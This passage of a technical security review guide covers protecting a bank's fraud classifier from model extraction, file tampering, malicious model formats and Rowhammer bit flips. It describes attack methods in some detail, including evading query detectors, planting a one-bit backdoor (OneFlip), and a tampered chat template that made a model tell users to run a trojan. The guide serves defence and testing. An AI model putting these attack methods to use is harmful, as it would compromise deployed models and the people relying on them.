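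According to Anthropic's description, as reported by Tom's Hardware, Moonshot passed its own customers' requests on to Claude in the ten-day case. If that is accurate, these were real customer questions, so a detector that compares content with normal traffic would have found little unusual.

### Matching queries across accounts

If an attacker spreads queries over many accounts, the operator can compare each query with recent ones from all accounts. Storing and comparing whole inputs takes too much computation for a busy service. *Blacklight*, which Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) designed for images, stores a short fingerprint of each image instead. It cuts the image into overlapping pieces, computes a short code for each piece and keeps a small selection of the codes. Nearly identical images share many codes, so they can be matched even when they come from different accounts.

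*Blacklight* was built to stop attackers who look for adversarial examples by sending many slightly different versions of one image. It identified all eight attacks in its authors' tests, often after a handful of queries. Three years later, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) defeated it and similar systems in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. Their attacker first sends queries to learn how similar two inputs can be before the service rejects one, then makes every later query just different enough to avoid rejection. The attack success rate rose from almost 0 to almost 100 percent on several datasets.

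Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021) built *SEAT*, a detector for model extraction that cancels an account after it sends too many similar queries. They designed their own attacks against it and found that it still made extraction 3.8 to 16 times as costly, although a very cheap attack would remain cheap even at sixteen times the cost. I expect operators to achieve something closer to this than to a detection rate of 100 percent.

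Matching suits the bank better than *PRADA* does, provided the bank also rounds its answers. If the bank returns exact probabilities, the attacker's 31 payments can be entirely dissimilar. Rounding forces the attacker to choose between thousands of dissimilar queries, which a quota can catch, and a few hundred searches for the point where the answer changes. Each search produces a series of payments, such as £400, £500, £450 and £475, that agree in every other field. Honest customers rarely produce such a series, and the bank can look for it across all accounts with an ordinary database query.

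### A theoretical limit on detection

Karchmer (2022) asked whether any detector of this kind could come with a guarantee. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* covers every defence that decides whether to keep answering a caller based only on that caller's queries. Such a defence should be complete, meaning that honest callers can use the model freely, and sound, meaning that it stops attackers before they can reconstruct the model.

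Karchmer proved that no efficient defence has both properties for models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise, a well-studied problem in cryptography, is as hard as most cryptographers believe. The attacker uses a secret to generate queries that no efficient test can tell from honest ones, then uses the same secret to work out the model from the answers.

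The theorem concerns a theoretical attack on idealised inputs, which an unsophisticated attacker won't use, so detectors may still catch some attackers. It also leaves out evidence other than the queries, such as shared payment methods or accounts that all start work in the same second. Anthropic says it relied on such signs to connect DeepSeek's accounts. If a vendor claims that its software recognises extraction from queries alone, the reviewer should ask which attacks it was tested against, and should put more trust in evidence about who the callers are.

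Queries don't reveal a caller's intentions. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that developers sometimes authorise distillation, for example to adapt a model to a specialised field. Two callers could therefore send the same queries, one with permission and one without, and only the contract would distinguish them.

### Making each answer cost something

An operator who can't identify attackers can make every caller spend computing time. In a proof-of-work scheme, the service sends the caller a puzzle and releases the model's prediction only after the caller solves it. The usual puzzle is to find a number that, combined with a given text, hashes to a value starting with $k$ zero bits. This takes the caller $2^k$ tries on average, but the service can check the solution by computing a single hash.

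In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022) make callers solve a computational puzzle before they receive predictions. They use a measure from differential privacy to estimate how much information a caller's queries have revealed, and give harder puzzles to callers who have learned more. In their tests, attackers needed up to 100 times as much computation, while ordinary users needed at most about twice as much.

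A computer that makes a million tries a second takes about 0.13 seconds to solve a puzzle with 17 zero bits and about 17 seconds to solve one with 24. At the harder setting, a million answers would take one processor 194 days, or 194 processors one day. That might deter someone who wants to copy a large image classifier, but 31 answers would take under nine minutes. Shops also won't make customers wait 17 seconds at the checkout. An attacker with many accounts would also get easy puzzles throughout if the service keeps a separate estimate for each account.

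Charging for requests has a similar effect. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block, so that repeated attempts become expensive. An honest customer whose request is blocked by mistake also pays.

### Claimed results of the 2026 countermeasures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, cites early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that the figure refers to the amount of reasoning text extracted, and that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic measured the reduction itself, and no outsider has audited it. The company can count only the extraction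 it recognises, so the count would also have fallen if some distillers had switched to a method it doesn't recognise.

OpenAI's figures are easier to interpret because the company launched the attacks itself. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports that automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0 percent of attempts on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. Real attackers may use methods that OpenAI's automated attackers didn't try.

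Both companies are mainly protecting the reasoning, and a customer still receives the final answer and can train on it. The bank has nothing comparable to hide beyond the fraud probability. On several recent models, Anthropic lets only the account that created a piece of encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, use it again, so a banned distiller can't open new accounts and reuse what it collected. The bank can't restrict reuse of a fraud probability this way, because a shop can write it down.

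A low success rate also protects a small model less than it protects a language model. If 0.2 percent of 16,000 attempts succeeded, the attacker would get 32 pieces of reasoning, which are almost no use for training a language model. But an attacker needs only 31 exact probabilities to copy the bank's classifier, so 32 successes would be enough.

NSA, CISA and FBI also advise providers to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) offers some support for this. It changes how a model words its reasoning on mathematics problems, and copies trained on the result did significantly worse than copies trained on ordinary output from a model of equal accuracy. The tactic is a poor choice for the bank, because a shop that it wrongly suspected would ship goods to thieves or turn away honest customers without knowing why. The agencies also report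 that distillers check the quality of the responses to detect such countermeasures.

### Limits for a small model

Campaigns to copy language models involve many requests because the models are large. Google reported more than 100,000 requests in a single campaign, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Copying the fraud classifier takes a few thousand requests at most, so alarms set for campaigns of that size will miss it.

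The accounting does carry over to the bank, which should add up each caller's requests across all routes, link accounts that share an owner, an address or a bank account, and make new identities slow to obtain. The bank has an advantage over Anthropic and OpenAI because it has perhaps 300 partner shops and can know each by name. Even a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of callers would produce only three false alarms a day, and someone could phone all three shops.

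Each shop's query quota should be based on its sales. Suppose a shop that takes 200 payments a day may make 300 queries a day, leaving 100 to spare. If the model returns exact probabilities, a dishonest employee could use the spare queries to copy it the same afternoon. If it rounds probabilities to two places, the search for 31 points would take about four days. If it returns only decisions, an approximate copy would take eight or nine days. The delay helps the bank only if staff use that time to look for attacks. Staff who review callers once a week would probably notice the nine-day attack but could miss the four-day one.

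A patient shop can train a copy of the model without spare queries by saving the answers to its ordinary orders, about 73,000 a year. As with the purchased chat logs, no rate limit or detector will reveal this. The bank can forbid it by contract, send only as much detail as the shop needs, and rely on the shop not knowing some of the model's inputs, such as the age of the account.

The reviewer can test all of this with two keys for invented shops, without telling the monitoring team. A tester splits an extraction attack between the keys, stays within the permitted query rate and switches to another route halfway through. The reviewer then records when the first alarm went off, when the last answer arrived, and how often the copy agreed with the model on flagged payments by then. If agreement had already reached 95 percent, the bank should reduce the detail in its answers before spending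 money on a better detector.

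## Verifying that model files are unchanged

Query limits don't stop someone who can write to the fraud model's files. The model's 31 weights, including the bias $b$, fit in 124 bytes. If an intruder lowers $b$ by 4, every logit drops by 4. A payment that had a fraud probability of 0.5 then gets 0.018, just under the bank's threshold of 0.02, so the bank no longer flags payments that used to score between 0.02 and 0.5. The altered file has the same length as the original and loads without an error.

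### Digests

Comparing a model file's cryptographic digest with that of the approved file shows whether the file has changed. A hash function such as SHA-256 reads a file of any length and computes a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and altering a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the digest. Finding another file with the same digest as the approved file would take about $2^{256}$ tries, or $10^{77}$, by any method known today.

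A dishonest supplier has an easier task, because it can prepare two files in advance, a harmless one for approval and a harmful one to swap in later. It can vary both files until their hashes match, which takes about $2^{128}$ tries for SHA-256. That is still infeasible, but with MD5, an older function, an ordinary computer can produce matching pairs in seconds. The reviewer should therefore ask which function the bank uses.

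Many teams keep the digest in a small text file beside the model. Checking the model against this digest catches accidental damage, such as from an interrupted download or a failing disk. But an intruder who can write to the folder can replace the weights and overwrite the digest with a matching one, and the check will still succeed.

The bank therefore has to keep the digest somewhere the intruder can't write, such as the deployment settings. Kliukovkin (2026) calls this digest pinning in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*. The server computes the digest of whatever it downloads and does not start if that digest differs from the expected one. Pinning may be enough for one model on a few servers. With many models and suppliers, it becomes easier to sign each model and distribute one key than to send every new digest securely to every server.

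### Signatures

A signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. RSA, an old scheme still in wide use, shows the principle with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the digest is 4. The signer raises the digest to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

$$4^7 \bmod 33 = 16$$

The signature is 16. A verifier raises it to the power 3 and gets the digest back:

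$$16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$$

If an intruder changes the file so that its digest becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. The intruder would need the private key, 7, to sign the new digest. In this example, anyone can work out that key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys use a number with more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor.

A valid signature proves only that the holder of some private key signed the digest. The verifier also has to know whose key it is. In the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), the user therefore decides which signer to trust before checking any signature.

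In May 2026, attackers copied the description of a new OpenAI model into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and added a script that installed password-stealing software. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the repository reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated that number. The attackers could have signed every file with their own key and produced valid signatures, so a signature check would have revealed the fraud only if it required OpenAI's key.

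The key should also reach the verifier by a different route than the model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, the signature and the certificate containing the public key from NVIDIA's own servers. An intruder who controlled those servers could replace all three with a matching set. The bank should fetch the certificate once, confirm it with NVIDIA through a separate channel and keep its own copy.

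### The OpenSSF format

A model is usually stored as a folder of files. If the bank signed each file separately, an intruder could combine this month's weights with last year's preprocessing code, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason to sign the folder as a unit.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a software library that does this. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the library's first stable version in April. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the file format in June. For the fraud model, the folder might contain four files (the digests are invented).

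| File | Contents | Digest begins |
|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | The 31 numbers | 9c41 |
| features.json | Names, order and units of the 30 features | e07b |
| preprocess.py | Currency conversion, missing values, rescaling | 52da |
| decision.json | Model name, version, decision threshold | b816 |

To sign the folder, the software works as follows:

1. It computes the digest of every file.
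2. It writes a manifest, a list of each file's path and digest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the manifest, the signature and the details needed to check the key together in a new file, model.sig. Because this signature is "detached", the model's own files stay as they were.

Verification runs in the other direction:

1. The software checks that the signature fits the manifest and comes from the expected signer.
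2. It recomputes the digest of every file in the folder.
3. It compares the results with the manifest and fails if a file has changed, disappeared or been added.

In a Red Hat test, deleting a language model's config.json made verification fail, although the weights were intact. The software can also skip specified paths. For example, IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of IBM's Granite models to skip Git's version-control data. Verification doesn't detect changes in skipped paths, so a reviewer should read the list of exclusions.

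### Signing with an identity

A company that signs with its own key has to guard that key for years. Sigstore, a set of free signing services, replaces the long-lived key with a login, and the OpenSSF library uses it by default. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore's parts: a login system, certificates that tie keys to people or programs, and a log.

When the bank's training pipeline signs a model, it creates a new key pair and proves its identity to Sigstore. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to that identity. The pipeline signs the manifest and deletes the private key. A verifier later specifies the identity it expects, which for IBM's Granite models is an IBM email address, and doesn't need a stored key for the signer.

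Sigstore records each signing in a public, append-only log. The log computes a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until one remains. Altering or deleting an old entry would change that last digest, and anyone with an earlier copy of that digest could show that the log had been tampered with. Proving that one entry is in a log of a billion takes only about 30 digests, one for each level.

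An owner can use the log to detect misuse of its identity. If the bank signed twelve models this year and the log has thirteen entries under the pipeline's name, someone else has signed as the bank. The log doesn't prevent the extra signature, and it helps only if someone checks it. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity. Outsiders can also use a public log to see when the bank signs models. The OpenSSF format allows a private Sigstore instance, but then the bank must ensure that people who can sign models can't also rewrite the log.

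### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it says it was the first major model hub to do so. IBM signs its Granite models, partly to collect feedback. OpenSSF reports that Google's model site Kaggle has also integrated the format, but describes the work as a prototype that signs models during upload.

Signature checking has lagged behind signing. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that operators still had to set up signature checks by hand for model downloads. His evidence comes from KServe, a widely used program for running models on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on that checks signatures, but only for programs an operator has marked. NVIDIA's signatures therefore don't protect a customer who never runs the verification command.

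### From training to serving

The fraud model passes through several systems on its way to the first payment, and a change is possible between any two of them.

The training pipeline signs the model folder's manifest as soon as it has written the folder. The registry, where the bank keeps its approved models, checks that signature before anyone tests the model. After the tests, the person who approves the model signs the same manifest. The bank needs both signatures because the pipeline also signs failed experiments, which a server shouldn't accept.

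Each server checks the approver's signature on the files it downloads. This catches changes made in the registry's storage or on the network. Checking a very large model can be slow unless the server computes the digest during the download. Kliukovkin tested this on 140 gigabytes of data, which took 37 minutes to download. Computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1 percent to that time, while computing it in a separate pass afterwards added 53 percent. The bank's model is so small that neither delay would matter.

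The serving program should check the model files each time it loads them, because they may sit on the server's disk for months and are read again at every restart. In KServe, the download step doesn't run again when only the serving program restarts, so a check in that step wouldn't detect a file changed since the download. The serving program should read each file into memory once, compute the digest of those bytes and load the model from the same bytes. If it checks the file and then opens it a second time, an intruder can swap the file in between. Changes to memory after loading need other checks, such as attestation.

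If the bank converts the model before deploying it, for instance to make it faster, the original signature no longer matches. Such conversions are common with language models. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 popular repositories of compressed models, most of them made by someone other than the original developer. None recorded all the information an outsider needs to repeat the compression and get an identical file. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the target files from the published details. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files were identical to the last bit.

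A converter can sign its own output, but that signature doesn't show that the output came from the approved original. The bank should record every setting, repeat the conversion on a second machine, compare the digests and sign the converted file.

### Files that change decisions without touching a weight

A signature on the weights alone would stay valid if someone raised the threshold from 0.02 to 0.9. An intruder could tamper with the feature order just as easily. Suppose the model had two features, "new device" with a weight of 3 and "foreign currency" with a weight of 0.5, and a bias of −5. A payment in pounds from a new device gets a logit of −5 + 3 = −2, a fraud probability of 0.12, and the bank flags it. If an intruder swaps the two names in features.json, the same payment gets −5 + 0.5 = −4.5, a probability of 0.011, and passes. An intruder could also change the preprocessing code,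 including the values it fills in for missing data and the averages it uses for rescaling.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on language models that changes templates and configuration files, which developers often leave open to later edits even when they sign the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying it at the moment of use prevents the attack, but few developers on public model sites do this because they treat such files as ordinary code that they can keep editing.

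Some settings also come from outside the folder. If a server reads its threshold from a start-up option that overrides decision.json, the signature protects a value that the server does not use. The reviewer should check which threshold the running service applies and compare it with the one in the signed file. A different version of a library can also treat missing values differently, so the bank should sign the software image that contains the libraries.

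Exchange rates change daily, so they have to be updated between model releases. The bank could sign each day's rates separately, with the date, and have the server reject a file that is more than two days old or contains a rate that has moved by more than 10 percent.

### Files that run code

A model whose weights have been changed can give wrong answers. Worse, some model files can run a program on the server that loads them. An intruder could use such a file to read customers' payments or switch off the signature check.

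Pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects, stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Python carries out these instructions when it loads the file. Some of them import a function and call it with given inputs. A legitimate file uses these calls to rebuild parts of the model, but a tampered file can use them to run operating-system commands.

A safetensors file contains no instructions. Its header lists the name, shape and position of each table of numbers, and the loader copies the numbers that follow into memory. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) credits this layout with preventing code execution entirely. But an intruder can still lower the bias by 4 and leave a valid safetensors file, so the signature is needed to protect the model's decisions.

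Other formats fall in between. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) is the main source for the table.

| Format | What the loader does | Can the file run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, joblib | Carries out instructions | Yes, by design |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | Accepts only numbers and simple types from a pickle file | The loader blocks it |
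| Keras in safe mode; Skops | Rebuilds objects from a written description | It shouldn't, but researchers found six ways |
| ONNX | Assembles the model from a fixed list of operations | Unlikely |
| XGBoost's JSON format | Fills in a fixed type of model | The format stores no code |
| Safetensors | Copies numbers | No |

Digregorio and colleagues found three flaws in Keras and three in Skops, a format for the library scikit-learn, and the developers have since fixed them. Both formats describe the model in plain text, which the loader turns back into Python functions. When the researchers reported one of the Keras flaws, Google's security team replied that "models are code" and that it wouldn't treat safe mode as a security boundary. But the name "safe mode" reassures practitioners. Of the 53 the researchers surveyed, 44 worried about code execution with safe mode off and only 8 with it on.

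Pickle remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3 percent, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A restricted loader can handle most of these files, but in *PickleBall* (2025), 219 of 1,426 repositories with pickled models contained at least one that PyTorch's weights-only mode would not load. Teams that depend on such a model are likely to switch the restriction off. The bank can avoid the problem because its logistic regression needs only 31 numbers and a few lines of the bank's own code.

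### Malicious files and the scanners that look for them

Confirmed malicious models are rare. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. He looked for only one kind of attack, on a file format for running language models at home, so five is a minimum. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) examined 77,974 models in other formats and flagged 23 as suspicious.

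In Düzgün's main case, the attackers added a Windows trojan after the weights in the model file. Later they changed the chat template, the text that frames each request to the model, so that the model's replies began with a command to unpack the trojan. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian press report, adds that the model otherwise worked normally and that a computer became infected only if the user ran the command. A user who had pinned the digests of the first version would have noticed the new template but not the trojan, which was already in that version.

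Hugging Face scans uploads for dangerous code, but the scanners miss some malicious files and flag some harmless ones. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, one of the tools it uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25 percent. If 23 in 77,974 models are malicious, a scanner with that false-alarm rate would raise about 850 false alarms for each real one, even if it caught every malicious model. Their own scanner wrongly flagged only 0.7 percent and caught all 92 malicious files, but on a test set they had assembled themselves.

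Scanners also miss malicious files. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) disclosed three flaws that let such files get past PickleScan, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* reports that each had a severity of 9.3 out of 10. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded test files that exploited the flaws they had found. Two files in the Skops format were labelled "Safe" because none of Hugging Face's scanners could read that format. The reviewer should therefore ask which scanners examined a file.

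The dangerous part may be outside the model file. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a repository from November 2026 whose configuration file directed the loader to the attacker's code. If the user had allowed code from the repository, that code ran before the loader read any weights. A second repository from the same account had no weights and drew no warning.

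### When the signature is valid and the model is wrong

A thief with the bank's signing key can sign an altered model, and every server will accept it. The bank can keep the key in a hardware device that signs on request but never releases the key, although an intruder who controls the computer connected to it can still request signatures. Sigstore removes the long-lived key, but someone who steals the approver's login can then sign as the approver. If the bank requires signatures from both the pipeline and the approver, a thief has to take over two accounts. After a theft, the bank has to work out which signatures were made before it. The bank should use the log for this because a thief can falsify the date in a file but can't backdate a log entry.

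An intruder without the signing key can still restore an old model, because its signature remains valid. Suppose the bank retrained its classifier in March to catch gift-card scams. An intruder who can write to the storage could put back the January version, and the scams would pass again. Pinning the digest of the current version prevents this. Alternatively, the servers can refuse to run any version whose number in decision.json is below a minimum, which the bank must store where the intruder can't change it. A strict minimum would also stop the bank from returning to the January version in an emergency, unless it signed the January files again under a new version number.

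Kliukovkin's design for KServe, which the project was still reviewing in July 2026, has an "enforce" mode that refuses to start an unverified model and a "warn" mode that reports the problem but starts the model anyway. He allows warnings only for a limited time while an operator introduces signing. Enforcement has to block the model after any verification failure, including a missing signature or a crashed verifier, because otherwise an intruder can bypass the check by deleting model.sig. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* that hard-to-use tools can lead people to configure verification wrongly or skip it.

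The reviewer can test enforcement on a spare server in an afternoon. The reviewer changes one byte of the weights, then changes the threshold, adds a file, deletes the signature, signs the folder under another identity and restores an old version, restarting the server after each step. The server should refuse to start all six times. However, strict enforcement lets an intruder who can damage the stored files prevent new servers from starting. Keeping a second copy in separate storage mostly solves this problem, since the signature is valid wherever the files are stored.

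Google states that signing protects users only if the training systems were trustworthy. If someone plants a backdoor in a model before the bank approves it, the signature will still be valid, and finding the backdoor requires testing the model's behaviour. If every server records the digest of the model it loads, the bank can look up which servers ran the file once a backdoor is found, from which day, and which payments it has to check again.

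## Checking the model that is actually running

When a server checks a signature before loading the fraud model, the bank knows that the server read the approved bytes. The server then copies the model's 31 numbers into memory and computes every answer from that copy, which may stay there for months. An intruder with administrator rights can overwrite the copy while the file on disk still matches its signature. If another company hosts the model, the bank doesn't know which file that company's servers opened. Asking the host for a digest doesn't help, because a dishonest host can compute the digest from the approved file and serve a different model (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018, *VerIDeep*).

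### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can sometimes change memory without permission to write to it. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. In an attack called Rowhammer, the attacker rapidly reads one row many thousands of times, which makes nearby rows lose charge and can flip a bit there from 0 to 1 or back. The chip restores every charge a few dozen times a second, so the attacker has to flip the bit before the next refresh. The attacker also has to run a program on the same machine and get the victim's data placed next to rows that the program can read.

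In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most neural networks. They attacked four sections of memory on an NVIDIA A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 and flipped eight bits in total. They then loaded five image classifiers with 16-bit weights and shifted each model's position in memory up to 50 times, so that a flippable bit landed on a different weight each time. In the most damaging attempts, a single flip reduced accuracy from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent or less.

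The damage depends on which bit flips. A 16-bit weight has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 changes it to 32,768, while flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it to 0.5005. In the experiments, flips in the fraction reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Lin and colleagues found no flip in the damaging position for 32-bit weights, although they expected a longer search to find one. They also found no flips at all on two other GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

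An operator would soon notice a classifier that is almost always wrong. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, describe a much quieter attack, OneFlip, which plants a backdoor by flipping one bit of a 32-bit weight. Earlier attacks of this kind needed roughly 10 to 100 flips. OneFlip works in three steps:

1. The attacker studies a copy of the model and picks a weight in the last layer that a single flip would enlarge moderately, for example from 0.75 to 1.5.
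2. The attacker designs a trigger, a small pattern added to the input, that makes the neuron feeding this weight respond strongly. Its output might rise from 0.1 to 10.
3. The attacker flips the bit in the running model and sends inputs that contain the trigger.

For an ordinary input, the weight used to add 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 to one class's score and now adds 0.15, which rarely changes the prediction. With the trigger, it adds 15, which is usually enough for that class to win. Across four image datasets, models assigned triggered inputs to the attacker's chosen class 99.6 percent of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.06 percent. According to a press report reposted by CISO2CISO, the hardware included 16 gigabytes of Samsung DDR3 memory.

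The attacker needs the model's weights, some sample inputs and a program on the same machine. The memory cell holding the target bit must also be weak enough to flip. *ROBBIN* (2026) objects that one-flip attacks choose the bit first and don't guarantee that a given memory chip can flip it, since weak cells differ greatly from chip to chip. The 99.6 percent therefore applies only once the right bit has flipped.

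### What error-correcting memory stops

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. On workstation GPUs like the A6000, researchers believe that every 16 bytes of data have one byte of check bits. The memory controller can repair one flipped bit in that group and detect two. Three or more flipped bits can look like a different single-bit error, and the controller then makes the wrong repair without reporting anything.

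Error-correcting code (ECC) memory would have stopped the 2025 GPU attack. Lin and colleagues reported that ECC slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent and reduces available memory by about 6.5 percent. Many systems leave ECC off by default, and NVIDIA recommended switching it on.

That advice no longer offers complete protection. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to read the attacking rows far more often than the decoy rows that distract the chip's built-in defence. With ECC off, they got about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 using the 2025 method, and 378,000 on the A5000. Across four GPUs, they found 387 places where two bits flipped in one protected group and two places where three did.

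With ECC on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable double error about once an hour, which made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The GPU took about 10 milliseconds to shut down after detecting a double error, and programs kept using the corrupted data until then. Triple errors corrupted data silently. The researchers used these gaps to gain administrator rights and didn't try to alter a model, but an attacker with those rights could overwrite the weights directly.

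ECC still makes a silent change much harder, and the GPU keeps a count of corrected errors that any user can read. An attacker looking for a rare triple flip will normally cause many single flips first, so a sudden rise in corrected errors should trigger an alarm. The bank can also keep strangers' programs off the machine. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode assigns whole GPUs to one customer, which prevents the memory sharing that the 2025 attack needed.

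### Re-hashing the weights

The operator can look for changes by regularly computing a digest of the weights in memory. The reference digest also has to be computed from memory, immediately after a verified load, because many serving programs rearrange or convert the weights so that they no longer match the file.

Between two checks the operator is blind. If the bank checks every ten minutes, a change can affect about 7,000 payments before the next check, and half that number on average. An intruder who restores the original weights in time may escape altogether. For a change that lasts $d$ seconds and checks that are $T$ seconds apart, the chance of detection is

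$$P = \min(1,\, d/T)$$

if the intruder doesn't know when the checks run. A change lasting one minute has a 10 percent chance of being found. An intruder who does know the schedule can start just after a check and avoid detection every time, so the bank should vary the timing at random.

Undoing a Rowhammer flip is harder. Each cell that Lin and colleagues studied flipped in only one direction, so more hammering wouldn't normally restore the original bit. The change should last until the server reloads or overwrites the weights, and the next digest would reveal it.

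Frequent checks of a large model take a lot of computation. At two gigabytes a second, hashing 140 gigabytes takes 70 seconds and competes for memory access with the requests being served. The fraud model is only 124 bytes, so the server could check it in a few millionths of a second before every prediction, leaving almost no time for an undetected change between the check and the prediction.

But the attacker may leave the weights alone and change the code that runs the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this by flipping a bit in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, and report that their attack evaded all known defences because those generally work at the level of the model. The bank should therefore hash the program's code, the threshold and the preprocessing values as well. An intruder with full control of the machine could still alter the checking program, and a reviewer outside the machine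 can't see whether that program runs at all.

### Canary inputs

A reviewer who can only send requests has to judge the model by its answers. The simplest method is to run some inputs through the approved model, store the answers, send the same inputs to the live service regularly and compare. These are canary inputs. If a change to the model alters the answer to each canary independently with probability $q$, then $n$ canaries reveal it with probability

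$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.1$, 22 canaries detect the change 90 percent of the time, since $0.9^{22}$ is about 0.098. For 99 percent, the bank needs 44. The canaries have to differ from one another, because the model's outputs for 22 coffee purchases at the same café would probably all change or all stay the same, so the 22 would detect a change little more often than one would.

The fraud model allows a much stronger test. Its 31 numbers can be calculated from the exact probabilities it gives 31 suitably different payments, which makes it easy for a thief to copy. This also means that if 31 such canaries still get exactly the stored probabilities, none of the numbers has changed. The bank should add two canaries to test the threshold, one payment with a fraud probability of 0.021 and one with 0.019, and check that the service flags only the first.

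Even this test works only if the service applies the same formula to every payment. Suppose someone has added a line of code that approves any payment of £217.43 at a florist, and only one ordinary payment in ten million fits that description. The chance that a set of 22 canaries includes such a payment is about two in a million. Sending 22 new canaries every hour for a year would raise the chance to 2 percent, and repeating the same 22 wouldn't raise it at all. Ordinary canaries are therefore very unlikely to reveal a secret trigger like this, and finding one takes methods designed to search for hidden behaviour.

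### Inputs chosen to react to changed weights

A reviewer can detect small changes with fewer queries by choosing inputs whose answers depend strongly on the weights. He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, define the sensitivity of an input $x$ as

$$S(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\rVert_F^2$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $W$ the weights under test. The derivative measures how much each output moves when one weight moves slightly, and the formula adds up the squares for all outputs and weights.

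In logistic regression, the derivative of the probability with respect to weight $w_i$ is $p(1-p)x_i$. For the same nonzero feature value, a probability of 0.5 is therefore about 250 times as sensitive to a small change in the weight as a probability of 0.001. If a weight increases by 0.1 and the feature has the value 1, the first probability rises from 0.5 to 0.525 and the second from 0.001 to 0.0011. After rounding to two decimal places, only the first change is visible. Changing a weight has no effect when its feature is 0, so a payment in pounds can't test the weight for "foreign currency".

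Neural networks have the same blind spot, since an inactive neuron hides changes in the weights that lead out of it. The method of He and colleagues takes this into account:

1. Start with an ordinary input and compute how each small change to it would affect its sensitivity.
2. Change the input in the direction that raises the sensitivity, repeat, and stop before it looks unlike an ordinary input.
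3. Produce several hundred such inputs.
4. Choose a few that together activate as many neurons as possible, and store them with the approved model's answers.

The table shows how often the method missed four kinds of change in image classifiers when the service returned only the top class.

| Change to the model | 1 sensitive input | 3 sensitive inputs | Ordinary inputs needed to miss 1% or less |
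|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted by retraining | 5.9% | under 0.01% | 21 |
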